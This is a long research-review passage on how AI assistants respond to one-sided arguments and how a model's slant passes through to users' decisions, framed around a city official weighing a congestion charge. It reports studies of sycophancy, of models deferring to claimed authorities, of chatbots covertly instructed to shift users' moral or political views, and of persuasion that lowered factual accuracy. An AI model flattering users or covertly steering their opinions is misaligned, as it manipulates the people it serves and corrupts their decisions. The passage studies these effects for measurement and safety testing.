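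Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, poses this problem in his essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* A "clever arguer", hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond, must say only true things but can leave some out. Yudkowsky argues in a related essay, *The Bottom Line*, that the arguer's written conclusion is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. By the same reasoning, the charity's closing line that the city should go ahead gives the official evidence only of whose brief it is.

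The rest of the brief can still be informative, because some false claims are hard to argue for and an unusually good case therefore counts in a claim's favour. In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggests comparing the case with what a capable advocate would have produced if the evidence were evenly balanced. Confidence should rise if the case is better than that and fall if it is worse. With the figures above, the charity had a 5% chance of falling short of five arguments if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If it manages only two, the assistant's confidence should drop from 0.60 to about 0.43, even though both arguments support the claim. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* treats arguments as random draws from a distribution and reaches a similar result. Once readers allow for filtering, a weak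 argument for one side can properly shift them towards the other.

The reader can draw conclusions from missing arguments only if they know the advocate had finished, though. Another comment gives the example of an arguer struck by lightning at the start of the pitch, where the reader can infer nothing from the arguments that never came. An assistant is in much the same position when its search software passes on only three sentences of a long report.

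Economists who study selective disclosure have worked out when silence is informative. Suppose every restaurant has a hygiene grade from 1 to 5 and can choose whether to display it. Restaurants with a 5 will display it. Customers then assume that the others have a 4 at best, so restaurants with a 4 gain by displaying theirs. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until customers take a missing grade to mean a 1. This "unravelling" works because customers know that every restaurant has a grade. Similarly, if the official knows that the charity commissioned a traffic study and the brief leaves out the result, the official can infer that the result was probably unhelpful. An assistant reading the same brief may not know that the study exists, in which case it can't make that inference.

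A reader who cannot tell good arguments from bad ones might do best to ignore them. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* defends this response. When Alexander read fringe ancient history as a young reader, one theory seemed obviously right, then its rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to those. Several equally convincing writers held theories that could not all be true. Alexander concludes that if false arguments in a field sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence of truth, and an amateur should stick with the professors. Alexander follows this rule only for notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields, but recommends it much more widely to others, arguing that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time. Alexander concedes that only people who still take strange arguments seriously can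 discover that something basic is wrong. A model that applied the rule everywhere would answer 60 no matter what the official attached.

A careful reader of the 340 letters would verify what facts they can, such as the shop receipts, and count each fact once however many copies arrive. They would ask whether the organiser could have written the same letter if the charge were going to work, and whether an obvious argument is missing. The signatures are good evidence that many residents object, which may well matter to the decision, but poor evidence about traffic. The reader's view of what the charge would do should not move far until they have read the supporters' case just as carefully.

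### Arguments that belong to another question

Cisneros-Velarde tested whether models respond to the content of arguments by giving each question the arguments written for a different one. When presented as a block of text, the matching arguments had raised gpt-oss-120b's YES answers from 4 to 18 of the 30 questions. With arguments from another question in the same class (history, politics or religion), it answered YES to 6, and with arguments from a different class, to 5. Llama 3.3 70B went from 3 to 13 with the matching arguments and to 2 with either kind of mismatched ones. The content of the arguments clearly mattered. The sample prompt in the original test also asserted the conclusion, which could have swayed the models by itself. If the switched prompts kept that sentence, the assertion alone had little effect.

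The stray arguments still changed answers. When they came from the same class, gpt-oss-120b's NO answers doubled from 9 to 18 and its neutral answers fell from 17 to 6. The model may have answered NO because the conclusion did not follow from the text before it. But sentences about an unrelated subject are hardly an argument, so they don't count against a claim the way a weak argument from a capable advocate can.

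Two small models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, are exceptions. When they had to answer a direct question with "I agree" or "I disagree", arguments from the same class worked exactly as well as the right ones. Every figure in those cells matches the original experiment to the last digit, so either the content of the arguments had little effect on these models or the table contains a copying error.

Even a clean result would only show that a model can recognise relevance. Fairly crude topic matching would be enough to tell that an argument about a military alliance has no bearing on a medieval schism. To weigh arguments, a model must also respond more to a strong argument than to a weak one on the same question, and allow for who chose them. Seven arguments did not reliably work better than three, which is consistent with a model that discounts arguments selected by an advocate, but also with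 one that ignores how much support it has seen.

### Varying who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues kept each question the same and varied the apparent support for a wrong answer. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 difficult multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that another model rated most plausible, so that it would be tempting.

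The same false claim had more effect on models when it came from a professor, a textbook or several independent sources than when the user said they believed it. An unsupported claim had somewhat more effect coming from the user than from a friend of the user. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave its accuracy as 90% than when it gave 50% or 20%.

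A model can be right to follow a false claim. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model is 80% sure of its own answer and divides the remaining 20% evenly among the others. A source that is right 90% of the time then names a different option. If the source's mistakes fall evenly across the wrong options, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the named option from about 2% to about 65%, so the model should switch. A source that is right only 20% of the time should raise it to about 5%.

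To test whether models were trying to please the user, the researchers varied who would see the answer. In one version the user would see it and could respond, while in the other only an independent grader would see it. The researchers also added a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the reply, to check that models understood the arrangement. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both versions. This makes deliberate flattery an unlikely explanation, although training that rewarded agreement could have left a habit that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

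### The trade-off between deference and learning

A model can be sensitive to sources without giving each one the right weight. In a further comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, and for these the added claim gave the right answer.

| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted a credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

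A test of sycophancy alone would favour Opus 5. But since half of the credible sources' claims were correct, Opus 5 must have failed to accept at least 46% of the correct ones, even if it never accepted a false one. Sonnet 5 accepted nearly every claim from a credible source, true or false. A model that weighed claims well would have a low figure in the first column and, at least for the correct claims, a high one in the second. Prompts that warned models about users' claims, without mentioning other sources, lowered both rates, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the four commercial models.

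The researchers then looked for a common cause inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using only examples of deference to users, they identified 1,000 of each model's billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and set them to zero. On new questions, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, while its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. Setting 1,000 similar weights to zero at random had no effect. But zeroing the identified weights also made both models less responsive to reliable sources, including when the source was correcting a mistake.

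When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the selected weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with new examples of deference gave an overlap of 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, and a search based on factual recall gave about 1%. So deferring and responding to reliable sources depend on some of the same weights, which suggests that suppressing one may weaken the other.

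In the same experiments, some of the users' messages had the form of an argument but no content, such as "The relevant principle points to" a given option. Qwen gave in to these 72% of the time, compared with 38% when the user pushed back without offering a reason. An instruction to avoid being overly agreeable cut Llama's rate of giving in to plain pushback from 85% to 25%, but its rate for the empty arguments fell only from 90% to 79%. These are small, old models, but a tester who saw only that they changed their answers more often when the user gave a reason could easily have mistaken this for good judgement.

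### What carries over to contested questions

A source could have a 90% record on these questions because they all had correct answers, but nobody can have such a record on whether congestion charges are justified. A transport professor's opinion may deserve a lot of weight on traffic forecasts but very little extra weight on how to balance commuters' money against children's asthma. A model that has learned to trust professors may not make that distinction.

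In these experiments, a source's credibility was also just a description in the prompt. Most models moved nearly as far when the user reported a lookup tool's answer as when the tool itself returned it. If the same holds outside the experiments, an organiser could make a template letter more effective by adding "independent experts agree", even if the claim were false.

The shared machinery may not extend to opinions. Removing the 1,000 weights did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback on users' work or agreement with their moral views. Llama reversed a moral judgement under pressure from users 33% of the time before the removal and 28% after, and for Qwen the figures were 54% and 52%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that "sycophancy" may be one label for several distinct behaviours. The idea that deference is a by-product of useful updating therefore has good support on factual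 questions but much less on the kind the official asked.

### Checking a model against its own beliefs

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, avoid the need for an answer key by testing whether a model's probabilities fit together. Their tasks were predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an act was moral and judging whether it would be acceptable in a given culture. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, they asked the model for three probabilities and calculated what it should then believe:

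P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X))]

Here P(X) is the model's initial probability for X, and the other two terms are the probabilities it assigns to the evidence if X is true and if X is false. P\* is the consistent posterior, the probability of X that follows from the model's own numbers. The model's error is the gap between P\* and the probability it actually gives.

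They asked for that stated probability under three conditions: nobody expressed an opinion, a named third party believed that X would happen, or the user believed it. Since any opinion might be evidence, they counted only the extra movement from the second condition to the third as sycophancy. A model that goes from 0.70 to 0.95 because the user shares an opinion is treating that opinion as about eight times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, which is more weight than most passing remarks deserve.

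All six models moved further in response to the user's opinion than to a third party's. The extra movement, in log odds (the logarithm of the odds), ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. Starting from 60%, those shifts would lead to about 62% and 83%. GPT-4o mini responded mainly to somebody holding an opinion. A third party's view moved it by 0.32, and attributing the view to the user instead added only 0.08.

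Atwell and colleagues also report that the user's opinion increased the error of models that were already over-updating and usually reduced it for those that were under-updating. The increase is nearly true by definition, because those models' answers were already too high and then rose further. When the opinion reduced the error, it moved the model in the right direction for a bad reason. The errors before anyone gave an opinion are more telling, with a typical gap between stated and consistent beliefs that ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. These older and mostly small models were poor at combining evidence even without a user's opinion to influence them.

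The standard has two weaknesses. P\* leaves out the user's opinion, so a model can be marked as making an error when it sensibly gives some weight to a well-informed user. A consistent model can also be badly wrong. An assistant might estimate that a campaign letter is 20 times more likely if the charge would fail, and update exactly as the formula requires, without accounting for the fact that campaigners write such letters whether or not it would fail.

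Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on this measure by fine-tuning it on its own most consistent answers, using the same target whether or not anyone had expressed an opinion. The extra movement for the user fell by about 90%, from 1.16 to 0.12. But movement in response to a third party rose from roughly zero to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion, compared with no opinion, fell by only a third. When the researchers sampled each answer five times, the total rose from 0.51 to 0.77. The model had become more consistent overall and treated users and third parties more alike, largely because it now deferred to third parties too. That added deference is hardly an improvement for an official with 340 letters from third parties. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two answers, did better. It cut the extra movement for the user to 0.41 and the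 total to 0.70, though the response to third parties also rose.

### What persuades models and what persuades people

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares models' reactions to arguments with people's. It uses posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion, invite objections and mark any reply that changes their mind. For 2,262 posts, it pairs replies that changed the poster's mind with replies that did not. Eight models play the poster and judge whether each reply would change their view.

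The models' judgements differed from the authors' in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from tossing a coin. Agreement scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the authors.

People and models both responded to longer replies and links. People were more open to replies with new material and confident language, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. Purely emotional appeals, which made up only 1% of replies, persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%. Models gave more weight than people to signs of credibility, such as personal expertise or an appeal to authority. The models' preferences fit the other experiments, in which models responded to topical relevance and impressive sources.

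None of this shows that people weigh arguments better than models do. Confident language is a poor reason to change one's mind, so a model that discounts it may be the better judge. Even a thoughtful person would struggle to guess what persuaded a particular stranger. The finding more relevant to the official's problem is that the gap between models and people was about the same for claims of fact, value and policy, which gives no sign that models respond to arguments differently on value questions. This evidence is only indirect, because agreeing with people is not the same as weighing arguments well.

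The models' judgements also depended heavily on their assigned role. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the author, 38% of its judgements wrongly accepted a reply that had failed. When it predicted the author's reaction as an outside observer, wrong acceptances fell to 9%, while wrong rejections rose from 8% to 38%. The arguments were the same in both roles, so a good part of the movement came from the instructions.

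### A test for contested questions

Combining these methods could show whether a model weighs reasons on a question like the congestion charge. The testers would need pairs of arguments, one strong and one weak, on the same side of the question. To avoid relying on an answer key, they could ask supporters and opponents of the charge to rate the arguments, then keep only the pairs that both groups rank the same way. They would then change one feature of the file at a time.

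| Change to the file | Response of a model that weighs reasons | Response of a model that defers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments replace strong ones | Moves much less | Moves about as far |
| A note says a campaigner picked the arguments, where before they were a random sample | Moves less | Moves about as far |
| The letters add "independent experts agree", with no names | Hardly moves further | Moves further |
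| 340 copies replace one copy | Hardly moves further | Moves much further |

The note about the campaigner matters most for one-sided briefs, and the BASIL formula can supplement it. In a separate session, the testers would ask the assistant how likely a campaigner would be to find five such arguments if the charge were going to work, and if it were going to fail. The formula uses these answers to calculate how far the assistant's estimate should move. If the assistant answers "almost certain" to both but lowers its estimate by 18 points in response to the brief, it is contradicting itself, whatever the merits of the charge.

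In the comparison of copies, both files should state that 340 residents objected, because widespread opposition can be a legitimate reason to hesitate. The files then differ only in the repeated text. If the assistant moves from 60 to 57 with one copy of the letter and from 60 to 42 with all of them, repetition accounts for 15 of the 18 points. Supporters and opponents of the charge could agree that this 15-point shift was a mistake.

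## Whether users adopt the model's view

An assistant whose opinion has been steered harms the city's decision only if it also changes the official's judgement. In experiments, people tend to adopt some of a model's slant, though well under half, and many do not notice. Most participants were volunteers with little at stake, so the results are only a rough guide to how council officials would respond.

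### Help that carries a slant

The experiment closest to the official's situation is *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). Participants played a city mayor and divided leftover public money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, with help from a language model. The researchers randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral model, and told participants they would be working with AI language models but did not mention bias. In another task, participants gave their opinions on two fairly obscure political topics, one that liberals usually support and one that conservatives usually support.

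The study's title states its conclusion. Few other experiments have users talk to a steered model without knowing it is steered and then make a decision. But opinions on obscure topics should be among the easiest to change, and participants playing a mayor don't answer to voters. An official who has worked on road pricing for ten years would also bring much more knowledge of the subject to the conversation.

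An assistant can also influence people without giving any advice. In March 2026, *Science Advances* published two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), some participants wrote unaided, while others saw suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed and could accept them by pressing tab. The researchers had instructed the model that generated the suggestions to favour one side.

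In the first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, people who saw the model's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing and moved less, so the information alone does not explain the effect. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks in advance and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who saw suggestions moved towards the model's side, while those who wrote unaided did not.

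About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and telling people about the bias did not reduce the shift in their views. The experiments measured only short-term effects and were not designed to show why views shifted. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written. If so, the official may be more at risk when the assistant helps draft the briefing paper than when it answers the question.

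Factually accurate text can also carry a slant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries, all factually accurate, came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote a default version, a liberal one and a conservative one. Readers then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored those views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

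| Summary | Readers' average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 |

Changing the model's instructions from conservative to liberal moved readers' views by 0.31 points. The shift was small, but it came from reading two summaries with no errors for anyone to catch. Summarising is also much of what the official's assistant does with the 400 letters.

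The liberal summaries moved conservative readers about as far as liberal readers (0.19 and 0.21 points). This fits poorly with Mercier's view that people's mental checks lead them to reject messages that clash with their beliefs. The results for the conservative summaries fit that view better, because their effect was statistically significant only among conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with the model's own leaning and produced a less effective text.

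### Second opinions

Doctors and officials often form a view first and then check it against an assistant's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested this sequence with a simple task. Participants looked at 12 faces and said whether the group was more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI system and could change their own answer. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

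By that measure, people adopted about a third of the AI's contrary answers. The figure for a typical case may be lower, because the AI probably disagreed most often about groups of faces that were hard to judge. Judging faces also requires no values or arguments. People who have reasons for a view may hold it more firmly, or may find an articulate assistant's reasons better than their own.

Chatbots can also change people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's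 initial rating was above 5, and for strictness if it was below 5.

Among the 26 people it pushed towards strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Among the 47 it pushed towards leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the attempt to influence them.

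Part of this could be a statistical effect. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, and here the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Average ratings after the neutral chats were stable at about 5.4, but high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out in that average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the study had so few participants that the result needs repeating.

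Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, and those ratings shifted much less consistently than their ratings of immorality. A judge could likewise come to see an offence as less serious and still pass the same sentence. But the chatbot's instructions covered only immorality, so it may have said little about punishment. Changes in opinion may therefore overstate or understate changes in decisions.

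### When the model moves instead

Jiang and colleagues' debates allow a comparison of how far participants and chatbots shifted their positions, and the chatbots shifted more. The researchers told GPT-4o to take the opposite side from each participant on one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Participants debated the chatbot for at least ten minutes, while a comparison group read a fixed statement of the opposing view. The table gives the average change on a five-point scale, counting movement in either direction.

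| Group | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot that knew about the user | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Debating the standard chatbot changed people's ratings by only 0.12 points more than reading a statement did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between people's ratings and the chatbot's still fell by about half, from 3.46 points to 1.71.

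Because the chatbots moved towards their users' views, there is less reason to worry that they would shift users' opinions in the same direction. A chatbot like this would drift towards yes with a supporter of the congestion charge and towards no with an opponent, and neither person's view would change much.

The same shift by the chatbots strengthens the worry that they echo their users, because each user sees an apparently independent adviser soften its position and may conclude that their own arguments were good. The echo was only partial, though, because the chatbots on average moved towards neutral and did not adopt the user's side.

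The result for people is uncertain. Given the standard error that Jiang and colleagues report, the extra effect of a debate could be anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about 0.46 points, which is close to the shift in the writing experiments. A debate also invites people to defend a position they have already written down, whereas an official who asks an open question may not yet have a position to defend.

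### How agreement misleads an honest reasoner

Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle experiment shows how a chatbot that echoes people's guesses can make them more confident in a wrong one. Participants guessed the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

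| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random, following the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm whatever the user guessed. People who saw random sequences lost most of their confidence, which was usually right because most early guesses were wrong.

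Batista and Griffiths argue that this requires no wishful thinking by the user. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up in twos", and the sequences can use any even numbers from 2 to 20, with repeats. There are 1,000 such sequences, and only 8 of them go up in twos. A random sequence would therefore contradict the guess more than 99% of the time. When the chatbot shows 8-10-12, someone who takes it for a random example calculates

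P(8-10-12 | up in twos) / P(8-10-12 | any even numbers) = (1/8) / (1/1,000) = 125

and multiplies the odds on the guess by 125. The arithmetic is correct. But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fitted the guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true, so the odds should not have moved at all.

More examples make things worse. After n examples, a reasoner's belief in a hypothesis h follows

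log p(h | d₁, …, dₙ) = log p(h) + Σ log p(dᵢ | h) + a constant

where the sum runs over the examples d₁ to dₙ and the constant is the same for every hypothesis. If the examples come from the true process, the sum increasingly favours the hypothesis closest to the truth. If they come from the user's own hypothesis, it increasingly favours that one.

The official could make the same error by remarking that the charge will probably hurt shops and then asking what happened elsewhere. The assistant might list three cities where shops did struggle, but an official who takes them as typical will become more confident without good reason. Pass-through would not measure this increase in confidence, because the official was already opposed.

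The puzzle took most people about five minutes, and the stakes were low. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random group (16%) than in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed (2%). That might exaggerate the contrast a little, but it could hardly explain a fivefold difference in discovery rates. A bigger uncertainty is whether chatbots choose examples in the same way on political questions, where developers train them to be balanced.

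### What models do when nobody steers them

Models also influence people by default, which may be beneficial. *DeliberationBench* compares this influence with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again. The researchers took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people to each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

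After people discussed the proposals, their ratings had changed by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on general political questions and 1.30 on questions about AI. Around 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after these conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. The conversations about travel produced no such pattern, so the pattern came from discussing the proposals.

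In *DeliberationBench*, people who talked to a chatbot for ten minutes moved, on average, in roughly the direction that citizens move after careful and balanced discussion. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that models' influence is always harmful. But the paper acknowledges that agreement in direction does not show that the two groups reasoned in the same way. Half of the topics also concerned chatbots themselves, and a chatbot may be a poor guide to that subject.

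The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the chats. The researchers suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the chatbots' concessions in Jiang and colleagues' study.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others. GPT-5 got some of the lowest ratings but was about as influential as the rest. A city choosing an assistant would therefore learn little about its influence by asking staff how persuasive it seemed.

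Nobody had steered any of these models towards a side. The results therefore apply to an assistant that has read no letters and has no instructions from a vendor with an interest in car parks. They cannot show that a steered assistant would be harmless, but they do suggest that steering could spoil something useful.

### Models told to persuade

Trials in which researchers instruct a model to change people's minds suggest a rough upper limit on how far a steered assistant could shift users' views. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest such trials, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, instructions and extra training would move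 people 15.9 points, or 26.1 if they initially disagreed.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift that GPT-4o had produced remained. A decision made on the day of the conversation would reflect the full shift, while a vote several weeks later might reflect less than half.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, whereas an instruction to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. That instruction also made some models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. An official could catch many of these errors by checking every claim, but a conversation with that version could contain more than 25.

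Chen, Kalla and Le's trials in the United States compared chatbots with political advertising. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In a second experiment with newer models, the average effects ranged from 12 points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures measure the increase in the share of people who agreed, so they are not comparable with movements along a 100-point scale.

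The newer models also did as instructed, apart from one conversation in which Claude discussed both sides instead.

Chen and colleagues found no general advantage from telling models to use information. The instruction helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. They also describe an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which tested 12 models across three elections and found that facts did increase persuasion. Given this disagreement, a safety tester who tried only one style of instruction might badly underestimate what a model could do.

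*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. After coaching that included practice against the AI, the debaters who returned shifted views by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than AI.

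The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Without these limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time and answered almost instantly. The official's assistant writes that much and that quickly whether or not anyone has told it to persuade.

In the same study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Persuasive models can therefore change what people do as well as how they answer surveys, although a small donation is much easier to prompt than a change in city policy.

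These results may not be an upper limit, because people may resist a persuader more than they resist an adviser. Someone who meets a chatbot that argues relentlessly for one side has a reason to be on guard, while the official has asked for a recommendation and expects it to be impartial.

### Rough estimates of pass-through

Most of these experiments measured how far people's views moved but not how far the model's stance did, so estimating pass-through requires assumptions. For example, if a neutral model in the persuasion trials would sit at 50 out of 100 and one arguing a side sits at 0 or 100, the model's stance has moved 50 points. A 9.4-point shift in people's views is then a pass-through of about 19%.

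| Experiment | Movement of the model | Movement of people | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, liberal against conservative summaries | At most 4 points | 0.31 points | At least 8% |
| Biased writing assistants | 2 points, if from the middle of the scale to the end | Just under 0.5 points | Just under 25% |
| Jiang and colleagues, standard chatbot | Started 3.46 points from the user | At most 0.87 points towards it | At most 25% |
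| AI judgements of faces | Opposite answer | 32 percentage points | About 32% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, average persuader | 50 points, if from the middle to the end | 9.4 points | 19% |
| The same trials, strongest persuader | 50 points | 15.9 points | 32% |

The figures for the writing assistants and the persuasion trials depend on assumptions. If the biased writing assistant's position was milder than the end of the scale, people adopted a larger share of its slant. Jiang and colleagues' figure is an upper bound, because it counts people who moved away from the chatbot's view and because a written statement had almost as much effect.

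If the 8% to 32% range applied to the official, the assistant's 18-point drop would make them 1 to 6 points more opposed. The one-third used earlier for the congestion charge is therefore near the top of what these experiments support.

Low pass-through is not good in itself. If the assistant's rating fell because it had read a sound new traffic study, an official who ignored the change would make a worse decision but still score well for resistance in the experiments in the table.

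### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested doctors, judges or officials on decisions in their own field. None combined all three steps of steering a model with text an outsider could submit, recording how far its stance moved, and measuring the decisions of people who did not know it had been steered. Researchers have studied how such text shifts a model's stance and, separately, how a model's stance affects people's decisions, but the studies of people mostly used models that were directly instructed to take a side.

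A suitable trial would recruit transport officials and give them all the same fictional city, the same traffic data and the same assistant. For half of them, chosen at random, the assistant would have read a balanced set of letters, and for the other half the file with 340 copies of one objection. Each official would ask whatever they liked and then recommend for or against the charge, with a rating from 0 to 100. The researchers would also record the assistant's stance in each session. Pass-through would then be

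(D₁ − D₀) / (M₁ − M₀)

where D is the officials' average rating, M is the assistant's average stance, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the slanted and balanced files. If the assistant averaged 42 with the slanted file and 60 with the balanced one, and the officials averaged 51 and 55, pass-through would be 4/18, or about 22%. The officials must not read the letters themselves, because the formula assumes that the letters affect them only through the assistant.

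Cost may be one reason such trials are rare. If officials' ratings have a standard deviation of 24 points, a trial needs about 565 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. Also asking for a rating before the consultation could cut that to around 200 if the first and second ratings were closely related. But people who have already given a rating may be less willing to change it. Researchers could avoid this by taking the first rating some weeks earlier, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did.

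## Whether the shifts add up across many users

A shift of a few points in one official's opinion will rarely matter, but the same shift among millions of voters, or among a few hundred officials who decide on their behalf, could change policy. That would require enough people to ask the assistant and its answers to favor the same side. Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from single conversations arranged by researchers.

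### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and followed them through two months of chatbot use. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

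Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

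The covert effect depends heavily on how often the policy came up. Conversations that volunteers shared with Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT use in the United States, suggest that users would rarely mention it. Over a year, 65,689 adults shared 3.4 million conversations, or about one a week each. Politics, government or law featured in 7.8% of them, and 43% of those concerned society at large rather than the user's own affairs. At those rates, the average person would have about eight conversations in eight weeks, and only 0.27 of them would concern public affairs of any kind. People who join a chatbot experiment may well use the chatbot more, but many could still go eight weeks without mentioning one particular policy.

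The small average could therefore mean that covert argument reached only about 9% of the participants (0.034 / 0.36) but worked as well on them as an open conversation, or that it reached all of them and was about a tenth as effective. The first possibility is much more worrying for an official who asks about little except transport.

The experiment's size also limits its precision. With three equal groups of about 1,050 people and no adjustment for earlier answers, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about ±0.085 standard deviations. The true covert effect could then be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.12, which is still only a third of the effect of one open conversation. Adjusting for earlier answers would narrow this range.

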